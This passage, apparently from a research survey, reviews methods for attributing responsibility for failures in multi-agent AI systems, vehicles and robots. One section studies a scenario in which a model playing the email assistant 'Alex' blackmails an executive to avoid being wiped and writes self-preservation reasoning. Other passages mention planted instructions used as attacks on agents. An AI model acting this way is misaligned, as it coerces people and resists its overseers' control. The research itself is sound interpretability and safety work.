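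Neither label reflects how likely the checking agent was to catch the mistake. Suppose the research agent gets prices right 80% of the time and the checking agent catches 90% of mistakes. The chance of success is 98% at the start, 90% after the wrong price and 0% after the approval. If we divide responsibility in proportion to these drops, as Shen and colleagues did in their replay study, the checking agent gets 92%. If the checking agent caught only 10% of mistakes, the research agent would get 88%, but both labels would stay the same.

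"Inevitable" is also hard to apply literally to agents that choose partly at random, because the sending agent might look up the price by chance. Shen and colleagues deal with this by setting a threshold for the chance of success. Chen, Wang and colleagues rely on the agents' roles instead. If a later agent had the job of catching an error, the decisive step is the one where it failed to do so.

The Who&When definition is also ambiguous about how later actions change after the correction, when they are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means removing every later mistake, including unrelated ones, correcting the first mistake always leads to success, so the first mistake is always decisive. Liao and colleagues instead let the rest of the run continue from the correction, which may leave other mistakes in place.

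In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train tool-using agents and classify each action instead of attributing a failure to a single step. They distinguish between introducing an error, inheriting one, missing a chance to correct one, and correcting one. A language model classifies the actions using only what the agent could see at the time, so that it doesn't judge with hindsight.

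In the quotation example, the research agent introduced the error and the writing agent inherited it. If the checking agent could see that the prices didn't match, it missed a correction. In that case, Diao and colleagues would divide the penalty for the wrong price equally between the research agent and the checking agent, and give the writing agent none. They would penalise the research agent separately for the original mistake.

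### What fuller records add

The Who&When logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs prevent developers from reliably identifying the cause of at least 21% of the failures. For example, if an agent searches for the wrong year, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or received the wrong ones.

Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records each agent's full input, its tool calls and a description of the system. The benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent with separate planning and tool-use parts. Before discussing their labels, the experts agreed fairly well on which agent caused a failure (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) and less well on which step did (0.64). An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

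The researchers gave an automated investigator, which could search the trace for what it needed, different parts of the record:

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The inputs and the system description helped much more together than separately. An agent's input shows what it knew, while the system description shows what it was supposed to do, and an investigator often needs both to recognise a mistake.

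Letting the investigator re-run the system helped less, raising the number of correctly identified steps from 67 to 73 out of 220. This may be partly because the investigator re-ran only the steps it already suspected from reading the trace, so it could not discover a step it had overlooked. The labels also came from experts reading the traces, so if a re-run showed that an expert was wrong, reporting the correct step would count as an error.

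### When a log fits two explanations

Diao and colleagues give a short proof that even a complete record of what the agents did may not determine what a correction would have achieved. Suppose a log contains two errors, E₁ and E₂, and a failure, F. The log fits both a model in which either error is enough to cause the failure (F = E₁ or E₂) and a model in which both are needed (F = E₁ and E₂). Correcting only E₁ would prevent the failure only under the second model.

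For example, suppose two agents each report sales of $600,000 for a different region, and a third concludes that total sales exceeded $1 million. The conclusion is wrong because both figures are too high, but the log does not contain the true figures. If true sales were $450,000 in each region, correcting one figure would give a total of $1.05 million, and the third agent would still reach the wrong conclusion. If they were $300,000 in each region, correcting one figure would give a total of $900,000, and the third agent would reach the right conclusion.

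The two definitions of the decisive step disagree in both cases:

| How the errors combine | Earliest step whose correction prevents failure | Earliest step at which failure is inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | None | First error |
| Both are needed | First error | Second error |

This assumes that correcting one figure does not change the other and that nobody checks the figures later. When no single correction would prevent the failure, Wang, Wang and colleagues choose the one that reduces it most. That doesn't help here if either error alone is enough to cause the failure, because correcting one figure leaves the conclusion just as wrong.

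An investigator could easily settle this question by looking up the true sales or re-running the last agent with one figure corrected, whereas in the two-server example more upload attempts could not reveal what would have happened. Diao and colleagues need a rule that works without looking up or re-running anything, so they give each responsible decision an equal share. They describe this as a neutral convention, not an estimate of each decision's causal contribution.

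Collecting more logs does not automatically solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark to find out how harmful instructions reached the agents. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had arrived through the responses of online services. The benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks, so the high share is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to it. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, they could not tell whether the route made any difference.

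### Tracing any action to its source

An investigator may also want to explain an action that did not lead to a failure, such as a refund that followed the rules or a refusal to help. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether a method can trace such actions to their source in the log.

The source of an agent's action depends on which question is asked about it. When a customer-service agent cancels a flight, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each action with a specific question. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions about which policy an action followed, where a detail came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour.

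Their method uses three small language models and doesn't need access to the model that acted. For each question:

1. They write an alternative action that leaves out the detail in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number.
2. They measure how strongly each part of the log affects a small model's preference for the real action over the alternative.
3. They give more weight to parts of the log that are relevant to the question.
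4. If all three models rank the same part first, that is the answer. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

This method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models Liu and colleagues tested. Without further tuning, it also found the right step in 24% of the short Who&When logs and 16% of the long ones, better than the original judges but well below EMFA and CHIEF. Liu and colleagues caution that their results identify the basis for an action in the visible log, not what caused it inside the model.

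*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. Its 1,351 traces are 409 ordinary actions, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals, each labelled with one main source. If an agent completes a user's request despite a planted instruction to do something else, the request is the source and the planted instruction is a distraction. For some unsafe actions, the labels also include the intermediate steps through which an attack took effect.

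One method reveals the log piece by piece and picks the piece that most increases the probability of the action. It found the main source for 62% of ordinary actions, 34% of unsafe actions and 15% of refusals. A second method removes one piece at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. It can miss a source that appears twice in the log, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

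## Measuring responsibility between vehicles, robots and pedestrians

The question of what would have happened if a car had not acted has no clear meaning until an investigator chooses another move for comparison, because a car on a road has no neutral option. If it stops, the car behind may hit it, and if it keeps going, it may hit the car ahead. A support agent deciding whether to issue a refund does have a neutral option, since doing nothing leaves the money where it is.

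George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, give every road user a default move, which they call its *move de rigueur*. They measure how much an agent's actual move, compared with its default, reduced the safe moves open to someone else.

### Feasible action-space reduction

The measure is called feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR. Its first version uses a simulated grid in which all agents move at once. Each agent can stay put or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it doesn't cause a collision with another agent or the edge of the map.

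Let n<sub>j</sub> be the number of feasible moves agent j has, given what the others do. Agent i's responsibility for agent j's situation is

FeAR<sub>i,j</sub> = [n<sub>j</sub>(i makes its default move) − n<sub>j</sub>(i makes its actual move)] / n<sub>j</sub>(i makes its default move)

All other agents keep their actual moves in both cases. A score of 1 means i left j with no safe move. George and colleagues call an agent *assertive* towards another if its score is positive and *courteous* if its score is negative. A negative score means the agent gave the other more room.

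In their simplest example, two agents are in a narrow lane with one empty cell between them, and the default is to stay put. Agent 1, on the left, has two free cells behind it, and agent 2 has at least four behind it. If agent 1 stayed put, agent 2 would have six safe moves: one cell left, staying, or one to four cells right. If agent 2 stayed put, agent 1 would have four safe moves: one or two cells left, staying, or one cell right. Instead, both step into the gap and collide.

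- Agent 1's step removes agent 2's move to the left. Agent 2's safe moves fall from 6 to 5, so agent 1 scores 1/6, or 0.17.
- Agent 2's step removes agent 1's move to the right. Agent 1's safe moves fall from 4 to 3, so agent 2 scores 1/4, or 0.25.

Each agent removed one move, but agent 2 scores higher because agent 1 had less room to begin with.

The scores don't depend on whether a collision happened, and they are not shares of responsibility for one. In another example, a car at a junction has one car approaching from behind and another crossing in front. The car behind scores 0.7 towards the middle car, and the crossing car scores 0.6. These scores are the same whether the middle car stays put and is hit from behind, moves forward one cell safely, or moves forward two cells and hits the crossing car. FeAR can therefore assess near misses, but explaining either of these crashes also requires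 considering what the middle car did.

### Choosing the default move

George and colleagues also tried defaults that require traffic in the lane to keep moving right. The table shows how the scores change:

| What happened | Default: stay put | Default: one cell right | Default: two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both moved one cell right | Agent 1: 0.17, agent 2: −0.25 | Agent 1: 0, agent 2: 0 | Agent 1: −0.25, agent 2: 0.17 |
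| They moved towards each other and collided | Agent 1: 0.17, agent 2: 0.25 | Agent 1: 0, agent 2: 0.40 | Agent 1: −0.25, agent 2: 0.50 |

In the first row, the default alone determines which agent is assertive. If both should have stayed put, agent 1 crowded agent 2 from behind. If both should have moved two cells, agent 2 held up agent 1 by moving only one.

No default behaviour is neutral in traffic, which is a reason to let a causal measure depend on the rules of the road, even though those rules don't change which moves were physically possible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) points out that standing still is acceptable in a supermarket aisle but not in a fast lane. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent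 on what a particular society accepts. If the default is explicit, other people can at least see the norm and dispute it.

An agent that makes its default move always scores zero towards others, however much it blocks them. Whoever sets the default can therefore clear an agent in advance, and each side in a dispute could propose a default that favours it. An investigator should choose the default before calculating any scores, then check whether other reasonable defaults change the result. In the collision, agent 2's score is positive under all three defaults, so the finding that it restricted agent 1 is fairly robust. Agent 1's score changes sign, so a finding against it would depend on the choice of default.

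The defaults must also be consistent, meaning that nobody would collide if everyone followed them. George and colleagues acknowledge that writing such defaults for every traffic situation is difficult.

### When two agents block the same moves

FeAR has the same trouble with overdetermination as the but-for test. Suppose a pedestrian would have six safe moves if a robot and a cyclist both stayed still, but each blocks the same two by moving. If only the robot or only the cyclist stayed still, the pedestrian would still have only four safe moves, so both score zero.

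George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by switching a whole group to its default moves at once. If both the robot and the cyclist had stayed still, the pedestrian would have had six safe moves instead of four, so the pair scores 2/6, or 0.33. The paper distinguishes several kinds of influence:

- **Solo:** the agent has a positive score by itself.
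- **Coupled:** each member of a group scores zero alone, but the group has a positive score, like the robot and the cyclist.
- **Mediated:** the agent scores zero alone but increases the score of a group that already has some influence. Suppose two people step into a corridor in front of a walker, one behind the other. The farther person makes no difference while the nearer one blocks the way, but the walker could go farther if both had stayed out than if only the nearer one had.
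- **Mediated coupled:** a group has a coupled influence that appears only in combination with another group.

To rank the agents that restricted a particular person, the researchers use this algorithm:

1. Exclude any agent with a negative individual score.
2. Test the remaining agents singly, then in pairs, then in larger groups. Put those with positive scores in the first tier.
3. Switch everyone in the first tier to their default moves, and look for agents or groups that would increase the score further. Put these in the second tier.
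4. Repeat until no remaining agent or group adds anything.

In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and crashes into four of them. The robot restricts only three pedestrians according to the individual scores, but all seven according to the group scores. For one pedestrian, the individual scores identify one assertive agent and the group scores identify four.

The researchers then simulated eight agents at an intersection, with 250 cases for each of three scenarios. In the *aggressive* scenario, agents started in random places and pushed across the intersection. In the *directed* scenario, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and slowed down. In the *random* scenario, they started in the same places as in the directed scenario but moved in any direction.

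Group scores revealed the most additional assertive agents in the aggressive scenario and the fewest in the random one. They generally revealed fewer when the other agents were farther away, and none at larger distances except in the aggressive scenario. The tiers ranked agents much as Shapley values did. In the robot example, these two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.93 for every affected agent, whereas the correlation between the tiers and the individual scores was as low as 0.42.

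These results show where individual scores miss something, but they don't validate the group scores. The group method can never find fewer assertive agents than the individual one, because it includes every influence an agent has alone. The tiers and Shapley values are also likely to agree because both use the same group scores. The simulated agents did not react to one another, so the experiment doesn't show how often people in a real crowd block the same moves.

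A tier also gives an agent's rank but not how much it contributed. Any agent with a solo influence goes in the first tier, even if it blocked only one move. George and colleagues suggest using the tiers to identify the assertive agents, then Shapley values to divide penalties among them.

### Continuous motion

Real road users aren't limited to 17 moves, so the 2025 version of FeAR describes an action as an acceleration with a strength and a direction, held constant for a short period. It divides the possible accelerations into small ranges, simulates each one, and counts a range as safe only if no acceleration in it leads to a collision. The total size of the safe ranges replaces the number of safe moves in the formula.

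In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to let it through. The default is for both to keep their current speed and direction. The robot's turn reduces the pedestrian's safe accelerations by 30%, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian scores −0.1 for giving the robot more room.

Blaming whichever agent accelerated would sometimes be wrong, however, because speeding up can be more courteous than slowing down. When two agents were already moving along crossing paths, the first scored 0.1 towards the second for slowing down and −0.2 for speeding up, because speeding up took it out of the way sooner.

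An agent can also use FeAR to choose what to do next. George and colleagues tested this with eight simulated agents, four of which were crossing one another's paths and could have become gridlocked. They calculated how each acceleration available to one of these four would affect the other seven agents. Most accelerations gave some agents more room and others less, so the choice depended on how the researchers combined the scores:

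- Minimising the average score weighs the benefits to some agents against the costs to others.
- Minimising the highest score protects the agent with the most to lose.
- Minimising the lowest score gives as much room as possible to one agent, whatever happens to the rest.

They also tried counting how many agents gained or lost room to move. The methods could lead to very different actions, so a designer still has to decide whose freedom of movement matters most. The researchers assumed that the agent predicted everyone else's movements correctly, which a real robot could not count on. The calculation is also too slow for real-time use, although a trained model might approximate it.

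### Rules that assign responsibility

Another approach is to write down what a careful driver must do and hold anyone who fails to do it responsible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty of care into equations based on five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

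For two cars travelling in the same lane and direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>f</sub>

or zero if this is negative. Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least b<sub>r</sub>, and the front car may brake at a rate of at most b<sub>f</sub>.

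Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the response time is 1 second. Let a = 2, b<sub>r</sub> = 4 and b<sub>f</sub> = 8, each in metres per second squared. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because excessive caution would block traffic.

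Once the distance is no longer safe, each car must make a *proper response*. The rear car must brake as described, and the front car must not brake harder than b<sub>f</sub>. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the cars will not collide if both respond properly, so if they collide, a car that failed to do so is responsible. Similar rules cover pedestrians. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light and the approaching car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them. If the car has enough room to stop, it must brake even though it has priority.

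The proof covers collisions, but the treatment of responsibility is less rigorous. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, gives only an informal argument that a proper response satisfies the principles of responsibility, because those principles have no formal definition.

RSS checks whether a driver broke a rule, but not whether breaking it made a difference or helped someone. For example, if a car brakes harder than b<sub>f</sub> to avoid a child and the car behind hits it, a strict reading of the rule could make the front car responsible. George and colleagues propose using RSS's proper response as FeAR's default move. An investigator could then measure whether departing from it gave each of the other road users more room or less. They also object that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out, which matters while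 people and automated cars share the road.

### Real traffic and human judgement

The three FeAR papers use constructed or simulated scenes, and none compares its scores with people's judgements. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites a study that calibrated the car-following rules in RSS using recordings of real everyday driving. Calibration can make following distances more realistic, but it doesn't establish who was responsible for a crash.

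Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used recordings of driving in Boston to learn how drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions (*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*). They assumed that each driver obeys a safety limit, which is stricter for drivers who take more responsibility. A recording can't show whether a driver slowed down for safety or for some other reason, so they favoured the strictest limits consistent with the recorded driving. The resulting model gives more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car waiting at an intersection than to one already crossing.

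They then used the model to control a simulated car in 120 scenes:

| Assumption about other drivers | Safety violations | Distance covered | Recorded driving that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| They may do the worst possible thing | 0.83% | 290 | 44.0% |
| They share responsibility equally | 2.50% | 309 | 8.1% |
| They follow the learned shares | 0.83% | 308 | 9.5% |

The learned shares made the car as safe as the worst-case assumption did and let it travel almost as far as equal sharing did. However, they fitted the recorded driving reserved for testing slightly less well than equal sharing did, so the results support using them to control a car more than to describe how drivers behave.

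Cosner and colleagues also applied the model to two crash scenes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of a second car, which kept accelerating. The turning car had more responsibility at first, but the second car broke its safety limit by much more just before the crash, so the researchers judged the second car ultimately culpable. They call this analysis subjective and say other interpretations are possible. They did not test whether the crash would still have happened if the second car had stopped accelerating.

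Responsibility can also refer to preventing a collision. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) measures how much each agent did to resolve a conflict, compared with keeping the same speed and direction. If a robot and a pedestrian walk straight towards each other and only the pedestrian steps aside, the pedestrian's responsibility is 100% and the robot's is 0%. A separate score, *engagement*, measures how much each agent made the conflict worse.

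In crowds simulated by Probst and colleagues, a robot that ignored everyone left the pedestrians with about 99% of the responsibility for avoiding it, while a robot that planned ahead took on about 33%. A low score isn't always a fault, since a pedestrian can't be expected to avoid a robot approaching from behind. The researchers plan to compare their scores with recordings of people walking, and say user studies could then show how much responsibility people expect a robot to take.

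People's sense of their own responsibility may not be a reliable standard either. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers of partially automated cars rated how responsible they felt. The researchers expected the ratings to relate to how often the drivers took over and how far the car strayed from its reference path, but the data did not confirm either relationship. Exploratory results suggested that drivers may feel less responsible when they make only subtle corrections, even though a small steering correction can prevent a crash.

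## Explaining behaviour with responsibility estimates

The drawn five-round game of Goofspiel had 19 combinations of cause and witness, but someone who asked why the agents didn't win would not want to hear all 19. An investigator turns a list of causes into an explanation by choosing what to compare the event with, ranking the causes, keeping a few, and putting them into words.

### From a list of causes to an explanation

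People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who expected the support agent to refuse the refund needs to hear that it never looked up the shop's rules, while someone who expected it to offer half the money may need to hear that the customer demanded the full amount. Comparing what happened with a specific alternative also excludes the causes common to both, such as the customer having written to the shop.

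Responsibility is a natural way to rank the remaining causes, because people tend to prefer explanations that cite highly responsible causes. A single vote for the winner helps explain a 6–5 election victory, where its Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility is 1, but explains very little about an 11–0 victory, where its degree is 1/6. A highly responsible cause is also more useful to know, because little else would have had to change for the outcome to depend on it.

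People also care how unusual a cause was, which the Chockler-Halpern degree ignores. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of human judgement by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas. In this model, people imagine alternatives similar to what happened and pick the causes that correlate most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives.

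Suppose a refund needs two approvals, and both agents approve. The first agent approves 90% of requests and the second only 10%, independently of each other. Each approval has a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. But across many imagined requests, payment has a correlation of 0.94 with the second agent's approval and only 0.10 with the first agent's. The model therefore predicts that people will explain the payment by citing the second agent's approval. This is a good short explanation, but it divides responsibility poorly because the first agent could have stopped the payment just as easily.

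Reporting only the top cause can also mislead. If either of two mistakes was enough to ruin a task, a developer who hears about one and fixes it will see the same failure again.

### Explaining a choice, an outcome or a prediction

Before ranking causes, an investigator has to decide what they are causes of. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. Researchers have no agreed classification. Beechey and colleagues instead separate an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions about it, and calculate Shapley values for each. The players are the features that the agent observes, such as the direction and distance on a road sign. The calculation hides some features and measures what changes:

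- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent chooses this action.
- **Outcome:** the expected reward, if the agent acts without the hidden features in this state but sees everything in all others.
- **Prediction:** an estimate of the expected reward, with the agent's behaviour unchanged.

The same feature can have opposite values for an outcome and a prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has a large positive value for the agent's next guess and for its reward, because it narrows down the possible codes. It has a large negative value for the prediction of how well the agent will do, because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code.

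These values depend on what the agent would do if it couldn't see a feature, which its policy doesn't specify. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's behaviour over the situations it encounters that match the features it can still see. For example, a vehicle might follow the direction on each sign and ignore the distance. If the sign that reads 10 miles on its route always points right, the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. The method then gives the distance half the credit for the turn, although the policy never uses it.

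Another option is to fill in the hidden features with values from unrelated situations. The distance then gets no credit, which is right for a causal explanation of the turn because changing the number on the sign would not have changed the vehicle's direction. However, the calculation may evaluate the policy on combinations of values that never occur.

### Simulating a vehicle's alternative futures

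Gyevnar and colleagues' system, CEMA, answers a passenger's questions about a self-driving car. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When the passenger asks why, CEMA does the following:

1. It goes back to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 futures from there. In each one, it draws the other vehicles' destinations and routes from the car's own predictions, and the car plans its route again.
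3. It records whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how the car did on measures such as travel time, acceleration and collisions.
4. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average results of the futures with and without one. The measure with the largest difference ranks first.
5. To find what prompted the lane change, it fits a logistic regression, a formula that here predicts whether the car changes lanes from what the vehicles do. The features with the largest weights rank first.
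6. It turns the top causes into sentences using fixed rules of grammar.

CEMA answers that changing lanes will shorten the journey. If the passenger asks why, CEMA adds that the other vehicle will be slower, and then that the other vehicle will decelerate and turn right. The passenger can also ask, "Why aren't you going straight?" CEMA then compares the futures in which the car goes straight with those in which it changes lanes. The researchers translated each question by hand into a form the system could use.

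CEMA fits separate regressions for the period before the lane change and the period from its start onwards. In a single regression, something that encouraged the lane change at one moment and discouraged it at another could appear to have no effect. The other vehicle's cutting in counts as a cause in the first period, and its slowing down counts as a cause in the second.

In four traffic scenarios, CEMA's causes agreed with explanations written by experts. It still found the main causes when the researchers expanded one scenario to 20 vehicles and 180 possible causes. However, each simulated future has fresh noise, so CEMA estimates what tends to cause a lane change from that position, which may differ from what caused this one. The second regression can also mistake effects for causes. If changing lanes lets the car speed up, the other vehicle will be "slower than us" partly because of the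 lane change.

A more direct way to test one influence is to remove it. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) consider a red car that overtakes and a green car that slows down. They simulate a world in which the red car doesn't overtake, and plan the green car's next move with and without the overtaking. If the two plans differ by more than a set amount, they conclude that the overtaking caused the green car to slow down.

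Planning for the green car requires knowing what its driver cares about. Howard and colleagues infer this from the driver's choice, by finding weights that give high scores to moves like the real one for goals such as speed, distance and staying in lane. They can then add a motive to the explanation, such as "as green wishes to prioritise safety". The motive has weaker support than the causal link, because the weight on safety is inferred from the same slowing down it is supposed to explain. A driver who slowed down to look for an exit could get the same weight.

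### Perturbing a policy's actions

A developer may want to know why a policy succeeds or fails in general, instead of why it made one choice. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, run the policy many times and add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out. They then fit a model with only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y:

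Y = αZ + noise

Z summarises everything the agent saw and did during the run. A second summary converts the shifts to the actions into a single shift in Z. The researchers fit both summaries so that the small model responds to the shifts in nearly the same way as the real system.

For example, suppose an agent takes two actions, where the second does not depend on the first, and the reward is 3A₁ + A₂ plus noise. Then Z = 3A₁ + A₂, and shifting the actions by δ₁ and δ₂ changes Z by 3δ₁ + δ₂. Raising the first action by 0.1 raises both Z and the average reward by 0.3. The summary shows that the first action matters three times as much as the second.

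For real policies, the researchers build Z from a separate curve for each variable at each time step. They can then plot which values at which moments lead to high or low rewards. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models with additive noise, at most one summary matches the system exactly, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The proof doesn't show that a given robot has an exact summary, and several approximate ones may fit about equally well.

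The method was tested on two policies for swinging a pendulum upright. The first did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. The second would have earned more by applying more torque in the negative direction, especially near the end of a run. It often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction instead of holding it upright, then swung it all the way round again. The finding about torque comes from the random shifts, and the finding about direction comes from comparing starting positions, which is also a fair test because those positions were random.

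In a simulation of a robot playing table tennis, the policy earned high rewards when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low rewards when the arm swung forward too early. It also struggled with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls supported this, since more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side. These patterns across many runs can't establish why the robot missed one particular ball. Small shifts also reveal little about how well a completely different stroke would have worked.

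When perturbing the actions is impractical, an investigator can look for causes in recorded play. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) do this for a strategy game in *CausalXRL*, using the number of units of each type as variables. They estimate how each number affects changes in the others, and draw an arrow where the effect is clearly different from zero. Experts who tried the tool in an exploratory study found it useful for inspecting an agent's strategy. But the arrows are reliable only if the variables include everything relevant, because an omitted factor that influences two variables could make one appear to affect the other.

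### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

An investigator can read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, but a stated reason may have had no influence on the action. Macar and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether to interview job applicants. When it writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning has already determined it.

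Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect by regenerating the text after it. They used 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They kept only the replacements with a different meaning, and compared the final answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

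D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each answer without the sentence, and q is its probability with the sentence. D is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had larger effects than sentences that did calculations. An older method, in which the model is interrupted and made to answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. The two results are compatible, because a calculation can supply the answer even if an earlier plan made that calculation almost certain. Similarly, the refund agent's payment call makes the payment, but its earlier decision made that call almost certain.

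### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied a stricter version of this test to a scenario adapted from research by the AI company Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. At 4:53 pm, it reads that an executive called Kyle Johnson will wipe it at 5 pm so that the firm can replace it. It also reads that he is having an affair, and that his marriage would end if this came out. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggest that they make the threat to avoid being wiped.

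The researchers collected 20 runs that led to blackmail from each of four publicly available reasoning models and regenerated the text 100 times for each sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

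Because models often restore what an investigator deletes, the researchers used two measures:

- **Resilience** is how many rounds of regeneration a sentence's content survives. After each round, they look for a sentence with a similar meaning in the new text. If they find one, they regenerate from that point, and they stop when the content no longer appears.
- **Effect** is the divergence between the responses with the sentence and the responses in re-runs where similar content never reappears. Macar and colleagues call this *counterfactual++ importance*.

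All types of sentence scored about the same when effects were measured without checking whether the content came back, but they differed under the stricter measure that included this check. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, surviving only about one to four rounds. Their effect was a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points for a response with a 50% chance. Planning sentences had a larger effect.

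Adding self-preservation sentences also barely changed the rate of blackmail, even when the model had generated them for that context. The method can detect large effects, since adding model-generated sentences that discouraged the plan, such as by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns, eliminated blackmail in some cases. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences rationalise the decision rather than cause it.

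The experiment shows that writing about survival matters little, but the threat of being wiped could still matter, because every re-run includes the emails about the wipe. The reasoning before the deleted sentence also remains and may already express the same concern. Planning sentences have a larger effect, but a sentence that proposes to threaten Kyle is nearly the decision itself, so its effect helps show when the model committed to blackmail but not why.

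### What regenerated text can reveal about internal computation

Regenerating text shows how a written sentence affects the text and actions that follow. It can't show whether the sentence accurately describes the computation that produced it, or whether the model uses information it never writes down. Macar and colleagues therefore call their result on self-preservation a null finding, not definitive evidence about the models' motives. They still consider it informative, because a model may have to write out its goals to reason about a situation too complex to handle in a single pass through its network.

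Bogdan and colleagues compared regeneration with a method that works inside the model. They stopped later text from drawing directly on a chosen sentence and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the later words. The two methods agreed only modestly about which sentences influenced which others, with an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because regeneration measures total effects and the internal method aims to measure direct ones. A weakness of the internal method is that blocking a sentence may put the model in a state it would never normally reach.

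A factor can also affect a decision through written reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model eight résumés and changed only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity or gender. Models almost never mention such biases, but the name changed how often the model made particular kinds of points about the applicant. On average, these changes in frequency accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the résumés. An explanation based on the written reasons would cite those points and omit the name, so an investigator has to change the name to find out whether it was responsible.

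### What people want from explanations

People seem to like CEMA's explanations. In one survey, 200 participants rated CEMA's explanations and the best ones other people had written. CEMA's scored about 3.3 out of 5 and the human ones slightly lower, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. Participants also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars after reading the explanations. However, more trust is an improvement only if the cars are trustworthy, and the survey did not test whether participants could tell good manoeuvres from bad ones.

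A later study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), examined which kinds of explanation people prefer. In the study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained why one car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the resulting 986 explanations.

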